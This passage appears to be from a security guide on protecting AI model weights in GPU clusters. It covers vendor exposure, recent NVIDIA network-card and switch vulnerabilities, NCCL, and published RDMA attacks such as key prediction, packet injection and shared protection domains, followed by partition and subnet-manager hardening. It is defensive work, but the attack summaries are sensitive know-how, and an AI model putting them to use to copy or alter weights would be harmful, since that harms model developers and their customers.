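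In-network reduction is attractive because it reduces traffic. In a ring all-reduce with k GPUs, each GPU sends 2(k − 1)/k times the size of its data, which is 1.5 times for four GPUs and nearly twice for a large group. With in-network reduction, each GPU sends its data once.

A large network may need several levels of switches. The lowest switches add the numbers from their own machines and pass partial sums up, and the top switch computes the total. The total travels back down through the same switches, so an attacker who controls one of the lowest switches can also collect the totals, which can be as sensitive as the weights.

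All-gathers involve no addition, so switches don't have to read the weights sent during sharded training, but they still can if the traffic is unencrypted. Turning off in-network reduction therefore does little for confidentiality on its own. It does remove an obstacle to encrypting gradients end to end between machines, because a switch can't do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers without the keys.

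The feature also adds software. NVIDIA's version is called SHARP, and UCC can use it as well. In NCCL, a network plugin can supply optional functions, called collNet, that speed up the part of an all-reduce that runs between machines. An inventory should record whether a job uses these functions, since a switch's data sheet shows only that the switch supports the feature.

### Count the vendors for three clusters

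For this count, a vendor is a company that can change what happens to the weights by shipping hardware, firmware or software. The table covers three common designs. Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) is Amazon's own network adapter.

| Part | NVIDIA GPUs with InfiniBand | NVIDIA GPUs on AWS with EFA | AMD GPUs with another maker's Ethernet cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU, its firmware and its driver | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | AMD |
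| Collective library | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | AMD |
| Network plugin | Usually none | AWS | Usually none, or the card's maker |
| Network card and its firmware | NVIDIA | AWS | The card's maker |
| Switches and their operating system | NVIDIA | AWS and any suppliers | The switch's maker |
| Network management | NVIDIA | AWS | The switch's maker |
| **Companies on the transfer path** | **1** | **At least 2** | **3** |
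| Server | Server maker | AWS | Server maker |
| CPU | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | AMD |
| Linux distribution | Distributor | AWS, with Amazon Linux | Distributor |
| **Companies including the host** | **4** | **At least 3** | **5** |

These counts depend on the configuration. The AMD cluster would have two companies on the transfer path if one company made both the network cards and the switches, and up to five if separate companies supplied the switch hardware, its operating system and the management software. An Intel CPU would add one more company on the host. An InfiniBand cluster with NVIDIA's own CPUs would involve one company fewer.

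These counts are also minimums, because they leave out the makers of PCIe switches, optical transceivers and the management controllers built into servers. If a company rents its cluster, the cloud provider also counts in the first and third designs. On AWS, the provider is already counted, but customers can't inspect the switches to find out who made them.

Open-source projects need a separate line in the count. All three clusters normally use the Linux kernel, PyTorch and rdma-core, and the AWS design adds libfabric and hwloc. Counting maintainers understates how many companies write this code. For example, more than one company contributed to the kernel's DMA-BUF code.

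Using fewer vendors doesn't necessarily lower the risk. An operator using NVIDIA GPUs and InfiniBand has one company to investigate, but an attacker who compromised that company's software releases could reach the GPU, the network card and the switches. With three companies, an attacker has more targets, although compromising any one of them may give access to less.

More vendors can also delay fixes. NVIDIA published a fix for a flaw in its network cards on 21 October 2025. Dell first published *DSA-2026-121* (2026), its notice of the corresponding server update, on 3 March 2026, more than four months later. An operator who relies on the server maker for firmware should count that delay as part of the exposure.

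Responsibility can also be unclear. In the NVIDIA forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company that maintains Dell servers for a financial customer asks whether it must install a GPU driver fix on an isolated network. Dell support had referred the company to NVIDIA, where it had no support contract.

### Published flaws in 2025 and 2026

Vendors disclose security flaws in bulletins, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE number, a public identifier for the flaw. NVIDIA's bulletins are public, and MITRE's official CVE record, *CVE-2026-24183*, links to a copy of one on GitHub.

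The table below relies on trackers and government notices that relay the bulletins. They include Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026). The May 2026 entry comes from the forum post, and the March entry from BeyondMachines. Operators should check the affected versions against NVIDIA's own text before deciding what to update.

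| Published | Component | Flaws | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July 2025 | DOCA-Host and Mellanox OFED, NVIDIA's RDMA software for hosts | One flaw | Not found |
| 2 September 2025 | BlueField, ConnectX, DOCA, Mellanox DPDK, Cumulus Linux and NVOS | At least four flaws | Up to 8.7 |
| 21 October 2025 | ConnectX and BlueField | Code execution through the management interface, for an attacker with high privileges | 6.7 |
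| 24 February 2026 | Cumulus Linux and NVOS | Three flaws, one of which lets a low-privileged user inject commands | 8.0 for the injection |
| 24 March 2026 | VIRTIO-Net and SNAP4 | Two flaws | Medium |
| May 2026 | GPU driver | A use-after-free that a local attacker can exploit | 8.8 |
| 1 July 2026 | ConnectX and BlueField | Two flaws that may allow code execution on the card | 9.0 each |
| 28 July 2026 | VIRTIO-Net on BlueField-3 | A virtual machine's user can write data to unintended memory locations | 9.0 |
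| 18 August 2026 | Cumulus Linux and NVOS | Three flaws | High |
| 25 August 2026 | Unified Fabric Manager | Flaws in multiple versions | Not found |

BlueField cards are NVIDIA network cards with an added processor that runs its own software. VIRTIO-Net lets a BlueField card provide virtual network devices. Cumulus Linux and NVOS are operating systems for switches.

Every row concerns NVIDIA, so the table can't support a comparison with other makers. An operator of the AMD cluster would have to check the bulletins from AMD and from the makers of the network card and the switch.

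#### Flaws in network cards

The two flaws published on 1 July are the most relevant to weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the card's command interface. To exploit it, an attacker needs access to a virtual function, a slice of the card that the host can assign to a virtual machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) gives the same description and score for the second flaw. The score reflects that the attacker needs only low privileges and that the effects can spread beyond the flawed component.

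A successful attacker could probably do whatever malicious firmware on the card could do, including access GPU memory that other customers had registered with the card. The published descriptions mention only code execution on the device, and OffSeq's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) lists no known attacks or public exploit code.

The October 2025 flaw was less serious because an attacker needed high privileges to exploit it. But someone with root on one host could use a flaw like this to move into the card, where reinstalling the operating system might not remove them.

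Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026) reports that an attacker needs only low privileges in a virtual machine to exploit the VIRTIO-Net flaw. NVIDIA found the flaw internally, and there were no reports of attacks at the time. The article doesn't mention whether an AI system helped find it. The other notices mainly cover effects and fixes, so we can't tell from them how many of these flaws AI systems found.

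#### Flaws in switches and network management

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the switch fixes of 18 August. One Cumulus Linux flaw lets a user gain higher privileges. Another, a buffer overflow that could allow code execution, is in the code that handles LLDP, a protocol network devices use to identify themselves to their neighbours. Because LLDP messages come from directly connected devices, an attacker might need only a rented server cabled to the switch. The fixed versions of Cumulus Linux are 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5.

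The NVOS flaw depends on narrower conditions. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NVOS SSH Auth Path Bypass in PKA-Only Mode* (2026), an administrator who restricts SSH logins to cryptographic keys could accidentally leave another way to log in, which is dangerous if nobody has replaced the default password. NVOS 25.0.2.4438 fixes the flaw for GB300 systems, and 25.0.2.6077 fixes it for the newest InfiniBand switches.

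UFM doesn't carry the traffic itself, but an attacker who controls it might add a machine to a victim's partition or change the routes.

The trackers list five UFM flaws, numbered CVE-2026-24166 to CVE-2026-24170. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* describes one that an attacker can exploit with crafted web requests, possibly to execute code. The description refers to an authenticated user, but the severity rating assumes the attacker has no privileges. An operator should assume that no privileges are needed until NVIDIA's text resolves the conflict. stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* covers another flaw, which requires only a low-privileged account. Two more require administrator rights, and the fifth is a cryptographic key built into the software.

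#### Why totals from trackers mislead

A stored copy of stack.watch's *NVIDIA Bluefield* from March 2026 lists no BlueField flaws for 2026 and predicts fewer than in 2025. By the end of July, NVIDIA had published three flaws that affect BlueField, each with a score of 9.0. The same page lists one flaw for 2025, although the September 2025 bulletin also covers BlueField. A tracker's total depends on how it assigns flaws to products and when someone checks it.

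### What NCCL's short record shows

One search turned up no CVE for NCCL itself. The nearest match, listed in the AI vulnerability database AVID (2026), was a flaw in PyTorch's `torch.cuda.nccl.reduce` function that lets a local attacker crash the program or otherwise stop it from working.

NCCL can have memory errors that have no CVE. NVIDIA's release notes for version 2.27.3 include fixes for memory corruption when a program splits a group of GPUs, and for memory corruption and race conditions (errors that depend on timing) in NCCL's monitoring service. NVIDIA listed these as ordinary bug fixes, as it did the proxy-service bug fixed in version 2.30.7, so anyone who checks only CVE databases will miss them.

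The gap in the record is somewhat reassuring. NVIDIA has a reporting process and issues CVE numbers for much less important software, such as its training frameworks, so it would probably have published any researcher's report of a way for an outsider to read weights through NCCL.

The evidence is weak, though, because NCCL is hard to study. Testing it properly takes several GPUs, ideally in several machines, and few people outside NVIDIA know the code well. An attacker also gains little from a flaw that works only between members of the same job, since those members often receive the weights anyway.

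That last point fails when some members of the group are less trustworthy than others. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer might put trainers and rented inference machines in one NCCL group. A memory error could then let an attacker who controls an inference machine take over a trainer and get the gradients, the optimizer's state and every later version of the model. A security review of NCCL's network-facing code, including its start-up sockets, monitoring service and proxy service, would be much better evidence than the number of CVEs.

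## Judge what protects weights once the kernel is off the data path

An attacker on an RDMA network may not need a software flaw to reach weights. When a NIC moves data without the kernel, many of the host's security tools no longer apply to that data, and most of the remaining protection comes from a few checks the NIC makes on each packet. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2021 and 2022 that attackers can get past several of these checks. They didn't test GPU clusters, so an operator has to work out which results apply there.

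### What the host loses

According to *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an RDMA design for programmable network cards, bypassing the operating system also bypasses all of its security features and access controls. This is true of the data phase, but the set-up phase still goes through the kernel, so most security tools are still partly useful there.

| Control on the host | Set-up phase | Data phase |
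| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall rules | Apply to the TCP connections on which programs exchange addresses and keys | Don't apply to RDMA packets |
| Packet capture | Can record those connections | Usually records nothing |
| System-call filters | Can stop a process from using the RDMA device | Have nothing to filter, because the program makes no system calls |
| Audit log | Can record that a process opened the device | Has no entry for any read or write |
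| Traffic counts per process | Include the set-up messages | Leave out the weights |
| Endpoint monitoring | Can detect a new process or an unexpected library | Typically can't inspect or count the transfers |

Packet capture sometimes still works. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) recorded RDMA connection messages with tcpdump, an ordinary capture tool. Operators can test whether this works on their own cards, but recording all traffic on a 400 Gb/s port at full speed would fill 50 GB of storage per second.

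For weights, the most serious loss is the audit record. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, notes that servers usually keep logs for investigating break-ins, but RDMA requests never appear in them. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (2020) lists "unauditable data-accesses" among the problems RDMA brings to data centres. If an attacker copied a model with remote reads, the host's logs would not show it.

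### What the kernel still controls

The kernel's page tables still stop one process from reading another's memory through the CPU. They also limit registration, because a program can normally register only memory it can access. An unprivileged process therefore can't use the NIC to expose another process's weights to the network unless it receives a DMA-BUF file descriptor for them.

The kernel can also log the calls that create and connect queue pairs. Xing and colleagues used eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to record which process made each call. An operator could use the same method to log every new RDMA connection with its process and destination. A training job has a known list of machines, so a queue pair connected to any other address would justify an alarm.

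Such a log would show who opened a connection but not what went over it. An attacker with root on the machine could also switch off the logging.

### What the NIC checks in each packet

Taranov and colleagues describe the order in which a NIC processes a packet. The NIC runs the checks in the first three rows on every packet, and the others only on remote reads and writes.

| Check | Size of the number | What an attacker needs to pass it |
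| --- | --- | --- |
| Checksums | 32 bits for the main one | Nothing secret, because the method is public |
| Queue pair number and sender's network address | 24 bits, plus the address | The number of an open connection and the address of its real partner |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | The number that the NIC expects next |
| rkey and protection domain | 32 bits for the key | A valid key for memory in the same domain as the connection |
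| Address and length | Varies | A range inside the registered region |
| Access rights | None | A region whose owner has allowed this type of access |

These checks work well against mistakes. A program with an outdated address or a key for the wrong buffer will almost certainly fail one of them, and the NIC will drop the request. According to Xing and colleagues, the NIC doesn't notify the receiving application when this happens, so failed attempts won't appear in the application's logs. Some invalid requests break the connection, which a monitoring tool can detect.

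An attacker is harder to stop, because nothing in the packet proves who sent it. With cryptographic authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the packet's contents, and the receiver rejects any packet with the wrong code. The standard RDMA transport has no such code and no encryption. The queue pair number, sequence number, rkey, address and data travel in plaintext, so someone who captures one write packet learns most of what they need to forge the next. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption.

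Even without capturing packets, an attacker could try to guess the queue pair number, sequence number and rkey, which total 80 bits. If all three were random and the attacker had to guess them together, trying every combination at 10 million packets per second would take almost 4 billion years. The ETH Zurich studies found that attackers can often infer the queue pair number and rkey, which leaves only the sequence number to guess. Taranov and colleagues tried all 16.8 million possible sequence numbers in 1.6 seconds.

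The check on access rights doesn't depend on keeping the rkey secret. If a program registers a buffer without remote-read permission, another machine can't read it even with an rkey.

Engineers knew about the general problem long before these studies. Pinkerton and Deleganes (2007), in *RFC 5042*, analysed the risks of spoofing, tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege in a related group of protocols that carry RDMA over the internet's transport protocols.

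### ReDMArk: predictable keys and shared domains

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) studied the InfiniBand design, which RoCE shares, and the NICs that implement it. They concluded that InfiniBand's security mechanisms are insufficient against attackers in the network and on the connected machines. Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks, four attacker models and eight mitigations in the study.

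The four attackers, as Xing and colleagues describe them, are:

- an ordinary user of another machine, who can run RDMA programs
- someone with root on another machine, who can also forge packets
- someone who controls the network itself
- malware on a machine that uses RDMA

In the study's code repository, Taranov and Rothenberger list the ten vulnerabilities. Six make keys, addresses or other numbers easier to guess. The rkeys aren't random enough, the key generator starts from the same state each time, and all protection domains share one generator. Memory regions often sit next to each other, queue pair numbers go up by one, and the starting sequence number can be fixed. The other four are the lack of encryption and authentication, the limited means of detecting attacks, the use of one protection domain for everything, and implicit on-demand paging, a mode that lets a program open its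 whole address space to RDMA with a single registration.

Suppose a card's keys are predictable because each new registration gets a key 100 higher than the previous one. A program that registers its own buffer and gets the key 5,000 can infer that 4,900 belongs to an earlier registration, perhaps another customer's. Xing and colleagues report that Broadcom cards did raise each key by a fixed amount, and that other cards used randomness with too few possible values.

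The protection domain should make a stolen or guessed key useless on another customer's connection, but it can't if a server program puts every customer's queue pair in the same domain. The NIC then accepts any valid key on any of the connections, and only the rkey separates the customers. ReDMArk found that many open-source RDMA programs use a single domain. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 public RDMA systems they examined used memory windows, which can limit access to one queue pair.

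The table lists the six attacks and what each would mean for someone protecting weights. The preconditions follow Xing and colleagues, and the last column is inferred from how RDMA works.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Effect on weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packet injection by impersonation | Root on another machine | The NIC accepts forged packets as the victim's | Could alter them |
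| Forcing a connection into an error state | Root on another machine, or a process on the victim's | The victim's connection breaks | Could interrupt a transfer |
| Unauthorised memory access | Their own RDMA connection to the same server, and a valid key | Reads or writes another client's memory | Could copy them |
| Using up queue pairs | The ability to run RDMA programs against the server | Others can't open new connections | Could stop a job from starting |
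| Overloading the NIC | The same | Other clients' read speed falls by a factor of 8 to 10 | Could slow transfers |
| Using RDMA to help malware | Malware on a machine that holds the data | Data leaves without an entry in the logs | Could copy them |

Unauthorised memory access can steal weights directly because the attacker uses a genuine connection, so the NIC sends its replies to the attacker. Breaking connections can help a thief indirectly. In plain data parallelism, the weights are broadcast at start-up, so an attacker who could force restarts would give a listener on the same network more chances to record them.

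### NeVerMore: injection without root

In ReDMArk, forging packets required root access. Taranov and colleagues removed that requirement for attackers on the same machine. They studied NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol for using storage drives across a network, but the weakness is in RDMA itself.

They considered two attackers. The local one has an ordinary user account on a machine at either end of the victim's connection and shares the physical NIC with the victim, with no virtualisation between them. The remote one has root on a different machine and can change its network address. Neither can listen to the traffic, so both have to guess the connection's numbers.

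The local attack works because an RDMA packet carries the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, and because the NICs didn't stop two programs from opening queue pairs aimed at the same remote partner. The receiving NIC therefore can't tell the attacker's packets from the victim's, and the operating system has no chance to intervene.

The researchers examined 31 NICs of five models: Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom. All of them assigned queue pair numbers in sequence, starting from a low fixed value after a restart. The main results were:

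- The local attacker could inject RDMA requests into other users' connections, including those of the kernel, on both InfiniBand and RoCE.
- The injection also worked on RoCE connections that the NICs encrypted with IPsec, because IPsec protects the path between two machines and both users share that path.
- The remote attacker succeeded on InfiniBand too. The subnet manager corrected the false address, but not quickly enough to prevent the injection. IPsec would stop this attacker on RoCE, but it isn't available for native InfiniBand.
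- An unprivileged user could overwrite any block on a remote drive, bypassing the permissions of the file system.
- Forged congestion messages cut one connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. This attack needed root.

An injection can also leave the victim's connection working normally, so an absence of connection errors doesn't rule one out.

Injection mainly lets an attacker change data, not copy it. The researchers' tool never received acknowledgements from the target, because the target's NIC replies to the partner it was set up with. The reply to an injected remote read would presumably go to that partner too. But an attacker who can change data may be able to get the weights in a second step. For example, someone who can overwrite any block of a drive can probably replace a program that runs as root.

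#### Short-lived and long-lived registration

The study compared two widely used storage programs whose differences matter for GPU clusters. The Linux kernel's driver registers memory for a single transfer and cancels the registration afterwards. SPDK, an open-source storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel, registers its memory once and uses the same key throughout. It also places that memory at a predictable address by default.

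The researchers could write into SPDK's buffers and make a client accept false data. The kernel driver was "mostly resilient", because an attacker would have to find the right key and address while they were still valid. SPDK's storage server had opened its memory to remote access that the protocol never uses, which made the attack possible on the server too.

### Apply the findings to a GPU cluster

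Neither study tested NCCL or GPU memory. The closest direct evidence is *LoRDMA* (2024), in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues sent short bursts of traffic through a cloud RDMA cluster and reduced the performance of NVIDIA's NCCL tests by 18% to 56%. Machines outside a job can therefore slow its transfers, but the attack didn't disclose any data.

#### NCCL's buffers stay registered

NCCL's staging buffers resemble SPDK's long-lived memory more than the kernel driver's. According to *reading nccl*, a blogger's notes on the source code, NCCL registers its receive buffers during connection setup, before any transfer. The key normally stays valid for as long as the connection does. The same can be true of application buffers registered for zero-copy transfers. An operator can check how a job sets `NCCL_LOCAL_REGISTER` and `NCCL_GRAPH_REGISTER`, which control that kind of registration.

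Some of these buffers probably allow remote reads as well as writes. The dummy read that NCCL may issue after a transfer has to pass the NIC's usual access check, so the receiving buffer's registration must allow remote reads. A machine connected through another queue pair in the same protection domain could then read the buffer too, if it had the rkey.

An auditor who finds one registration with narrow permissions should check for others on the same memory. NVIDIA's *protection domain operations* explains that a program can register the same memory several times, with different permissions and in different domains. A well-designed program could also use this feature to give each partner its own key and domain.

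#### Protection domains help only between programs

A protection domain normally belongs to one process, so two jobs on the same machine have different domains. An rkey from one job shouldn't work on the other's connections, and the ReDMArk attack on shared domains doesn't apply to them.

Inside a job, one NCCL process connects to many others. According to the blogger's notes, NCCL creates a protection domain when it accepts a connection, but it's unclear from them whether all connections on a card share one domain. If they do, any connected process could use a key meant for another. As with memory errors in NCCL, this matters mainly in groups that combine trainers with rented inference machines, where an inference machine might read a trainer's buffers.

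The greater risk is in newer weight-transfer systems that use remote reads. In TensorHub and similar designs, a machine keeps weights open for many receivers to read, which is the situation ReDMArk warns about. If the sender uses one protection domain and large registered regions, a receiver that should get only its own shard might be able to read the rest. Before relying on sharding to limit what each receiver gets, an operator should find out how the transfer library assigns protection domains and how much memory each key covers.

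#### The start-up exchange may be the easier target

The two sides of an NCCL connection exchange queue pair numbers and the rkey for the clear-to-send buffer over an ordinary socket. The keys for the data buffers are then sent over the RDMA network. Someone who can read both networks can therefore get the queue pair numbers and keys without having to predict them.

An attacker who can join the exchange is in an even better position, because NCCL will connect to any process that can pose as a group member and send it data like any other member. AMD's reference describes the 64-bit handshake number, but no source examined here describes cryptographic authentication of the exchange. Unless the operator protects the start-up network by other means, impersonating a member may well be easier than forging RDMA packets.

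In one of the attacks in NeVerMore, any user on the network could forge messages to the RDMA connection manager, a standard service for opening and closing connections, and make programs disconnect, even with IPsec on. NCCL exchanges its connection details over sockets instead, so its own connections shouldn't be open to this attack, though storage connections on the same machines may be.

#### The local attacker needs access to the card

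On a GPU server that runs a single job, the NeVerMore attacker might be a monitoring agent or a second container with access to the RDMA device. Either could inject data into NCCL's buffers and change weights or gradients. The same attack could work against reinforcement-learning systems that write new weights directly into the inference machines' GPU memory. A compromised training process doesn't need to inject data, because it can already read the weights.

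### Tests on newer cards and vendor fixes

The newest card in the NeVerMore tests was the ConnectX-6 Dx, while clusters with 400 Gb/s ports use later models. One search of the literature found no repeat of the key or injection tests on those models. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) covers recent hardware, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3, but it is about customers who slow others down by using up a card's resources.

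Taranov and colleagues notified Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before submitting their paper, which doesn't report a fix for the injection. Some RDMA vendors pointed them to Linux's existing RDMA controllers, which limit how many RDMA resources each user can take. The literature search didn't cover firmware release notes, so vendors may have since fixed some of the problems.

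Which findings are likely to persist depends on where the weakness is:

- The missing encryption and the missing sender number are part of the packet format. The researchers proposed adding a four-byte header with the sender's queue pair number, but this would mean changing the InfiniBand architecture. Without evidence of such a change, an operator should assume that both weaknesses remain.
- Vendors can improve the way a card generates keys and queue pair numbers. They could also make it refuse two queue pairs with the same remote partner, although the researchers warn that this check might slow down connection set-up and reveal other users' partners.
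- Shared protection domains and fixed starting sequence numbers are choices made by the developers of each program. A firmware update won't change them.

Operators can check the second group themselves. The ReDMArk repository has separate tests for rkeys and queue pair numbers, which they can run on their own cards with the current firmware. If the values look random, they are much harder to guess, but someone who can read the traffic can still get them from the packets.

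### When kernel bypass may be acceptable

There are two good arguments that all this matters less for a large AI cluster. One is that RDMA was designed for private networks whose machines all trust each other, and many clusters still run on such networks. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes the rkey model as suitable for trusted high-performance computing clusters and risky in public clouds. If a developer has the network to itself, no other customer can guess keys, forge packets or overload the cards.

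The other argument is that kernel bypass removes code from the data path. With GPUDirect RDMA, the kernel's network code no longer handles the bulk data or keeps plaintext copies of it. An attacker who sends malformed packets on the RDMA network also has less kernel code to attack.

The saving is smaller than it looks. The kernel's network code still runs because the start-up exchange uses TCP. On the data path, the NIC's closed transport logic replaces it. RDMA also adds kernel code for set-up. Mellanox's *Challenges of the RDMA Subsystem* (2019) put the RDMA part of Linux, including its drivers, at about 400,000 lines in 540 files.

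That code has flaws of its own. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-74584* (2026) describes how the Linux driver for Broadcom's RDMA cards gave programs a shared page of memory without clearing it first. Any user with access to the RDMA device could read up to 4,092 bytes of leftover kernel data.

The table compares these arguments for the five attackers from the first section.

| Attacker | Do the NIC's checks stop them? | Does a network with one tenant help? | Does removing kernel code from the data path help? |
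| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised process in the job | No, it has the keys and the connections | No | No |
| Another tenant | Partly, if the keys are hard to guess and the domains are separate | Yes, it removes this attacker | A little |
| Malicious network device | No, it can read every unencrypted packet | No, though fewer people can reach the devices | No |
| Machine's operator | No | Only if the developer also operates the machines | No, the operator can change the kernel or read the weights in other ways |
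| Someone with physical access | No | No | No |

Single tenancy therefore fully rules out only one of the five attackers, although most of the RDMA attacks above depend on that one. Taranov and colleagues also describe their local attacker as typical of private clusters, where several users share a machine. A company that lets different teams log in to the same GPU servers faces this attacker even if it owns the data center.

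The argument also fails if untrusted machines join the network later, as TensorHub's rented machines can. A storage or management network may also connect the cluster to systems that many more people use. An operator who relies on having one tenant needs to check every network that reaches the GPU servers, including the one that carries NCCL's start-up exchange.

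## Set up isolation on the hosts and the network, and test it

Isolation should start with the switches, because they keep enforcing their rules even if an attacker has root on every attached GPU server. Host settings come second because root can undo most of them, though they do restrict unprivileged processes and containers.

Every test needs to show that the forbidden connection fails and that the same tool succeeds on an allowed one, because a failure alone could mean the tool is broken.

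### Give RDMA its own network

Oracle rents GPU machines to customers who have root on them, so it has to plan for hostile tenants. It separates the front-end network, which connects to storage, other services and the internet, from the back-end network for RDMA and from the links between accelerators, such as NVLink. An operator protecting weights can separate its networks the same way and give the back-end network no route to the office network or the internet.

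RoCEv2, the current version, carries RDMA inside ordinary UDP/IP packets, so any router with a route to the destination will forward them. RDMA packets bypass firewall rules on the host, so omitting the route gives more protection than adding a host rule.

Isolation usually fails because a machine accidentally connects two networks. Docker, for example, turns on IP forwarding by default, which can make a GPU server route traffic between its front-end and back-end network cards. On each server, `ip route` should show no default route through an RDMA interface, and `sysctl net.ipv4.ip_forward` should return 0. If containers need forwarding, firewall rules should block it between the two networks. The operator should then confirm that an office machine cannot reach a back-end address and that a back-end interface cannot reach an outside address.

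### Close the start-up network to everyone else

A training job's start-up exchange often runs on a different network from the one that carries its weights. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the library's distributed features are "intended for internal communication only". They have no authorization protocol, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach a running job over the network can execute code with the rights of the user who started it.

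An attacker on the start-up network therefore doesn't need to forge RDMA packets, and InfiniBand partitions don't help if this traffic uses Ethernet.

PyTorch's maintainers don't count this behaviour as a vulnerability, which affects what security scanners report. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* covers a code-execution flaw in PyTorch's remote procedure calls. Debian left the flaw unfixed and marked it as a non-issue because PyTorch documents the feature for internal use only.

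The safest choice is a virtual network that contains only the job's machines, with a firewall on each host that accepts traffic only from the others. The firewalls work here because TCP traffic still passes through the kernel.

NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* explains that PyTorch's TCPStore, the service through which processes find each other, listens on all of a machine's interfaces even if the program gives it a private address. This exposed vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 in one configuration for transferring cached context. Version 0.8.5 forces the service onto the private interface. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features*, only an isolated network can protect vLLM's traffic between machines. vLLM also recommends using a dedicated network and setting `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific address.

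You can test the isolation by running a real job, listing its listening ports with `ss -ltnp`, and scanning those ports from the login, storage and management networks. None of them should accept a connection.

### InfiniBand: put each trust group in a partition

An InfiniBand partition is the counterpart of a virtual network on Ethernet. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key, in which fifteen bits identify the partition and one bit gives the type of membership. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, and limited members only with full members. The network card drops packets whose key doesn't match. The neighbouring switch also drops them, but only if the operator has turned on its partition enforcement.

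Every port also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach the port. NVIDIA's security guide tells operators to make all end nodes limited members of this partition, so that the nodes can't use it to reach each other. Oracle does this too, and makes each machine a full member of its customer's partition.

NVIDIA's documents differ on whether hosts are full members of the default partition by default. According to the guide, hosts under UFM, NVIDIA's management software, are full members unless the operator sets `default_membership = limited`. According to NVIDIA's manual for the subnet manager alone, only the manager's own port gets full membership. The operator can check by reading the partition key table on each port, for example in `/sys/class/infiniband/mlx5_0/ports/1/pkeys/`. The value 0x7fff means limited membership of the default partition, and 0xffff means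 full membership.

NCCL uses the first entry in the port's partition key table, normally the default partition, unless `NCCL_IB_PKEY` selects another. Once the operator restricts the default partition, jobs that still use it stop connecting. A common mistake is to restore full membership, when the right fix is to select the job's partition with `NCCL_IB_PKEY`.

The operator can test the isolation with `ib_write_bw`, which attempts RDMA writes between two machines. The writes should succeed within a partition and fail across partitions. They should also fail between two GPU servers over the default partition. The tool normally exchanges connection details over TCP first, so a blocked TCP port would also make it fail. The operator should check that the failure comes after this exchange.

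A partition key has several limits:

- It doesn't encrypt anything. The key travels in plaintext in each packet, and devices on the path can read the weights next to it.
- It doesn't separate members of the same partition. If trainers and rented inference machines share one, only rkeys and protection domains stand between them.
- It doesn't identify a user or process. Any program that can open the RDMA device can use the machine's partitions.
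- It doesn't apply to subnet management packets, the messages that configure the network.
- It doesn't prove which card is on a port. Membership follows the card's GUID, a 64-bit identifier.

Limited membership can help with the second problem. If trainers are full members and inference machines are limited members, the inference machines can fetch weights from the trainers but can't connect to each other. A system like TensorHub, in which inference machines pass weights to each other, wouldn't work in such a partition.

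### InfiniBand: tie each card to its cable

NVIDIA's warning about cards that report a false identity also applies to rented machines, because Oracle found that a host with root access to a card can change the card's GUID. If the subnet manager detects two cards with the same GUID, it may isolate both, including the one whose GUID was copied.

A static topology file solves this by listing, for every switch port, the GUID and type of the device that should be connected to it. Oracle records the GUIDs while testing the racks at the factory and generates the file from its inventory. If a card uses another card's GUID, the subnet manager disables only the port where that GUID doesn't belong.

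The file has to change whenever someone replaces a card or moves a cable. An operator who maintains it by hand will probably let it go stale, find that a repaired server won't connect, and turn the feature off. It is better to generate the file from the inventory as part of the repair process. An operator can test the feature by swapping two cables during maintenance, which should take both links down.

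### InfiniBand: protect the subnet manager

Ports accept configuration from whoever presents the right management key, or M_Key. An attacker who could act as the subnet manager could rewrite the partition tables, so partitions are only as strong as these keys. NVIDIA prefers that operators set the following options before they start the subnet manager:

| Setting | What it protects | NVIDIA's value |
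| --- | --- | --- |
| `m_key_per_port` | Configuration of ports, with a different key for each | true, with a random seed |
| `m_key_protection_level` | Reading as well as changing the configuration | 2 |
| `m_key_lease_period` | Recovery if the subnet manager fails | 60 seconds |
| `vs_key_enable` | Access by NVIDIA's diagnostic tools | 2 |
| `cc_key_enable` | Congestion-control settings | 2 |
| `n2n_key_enable` | Routing and fault messages between devices | 2 |
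| `ib_am_key` | In-network reduction, if the cluster uses it | Random |
| `sa_key` | Sensitive requests to the subnet manager's database | Random |
| `sm_key` | Handover from one subnet manager to another | Random |
| `allowed_sm_guids` | Which machines may run a subnet manager | A list, or 0 for no others |
| `periodic_key_update` | Replacement of keys | 1,440 minutes |

Some setting names differ between UFM's configuration file and the subnet manager's own, `opensm.conf`. According to NVIDIA's UFM manual, the subnet manager computes each per-port key from the port's GUID and a single configured value. GUIDs aren't secret, so anyone who reads that value from the configuration file could probably work out every key. Turning on periodic key updates avoids this, because the subnet manager then generates the keys at random.

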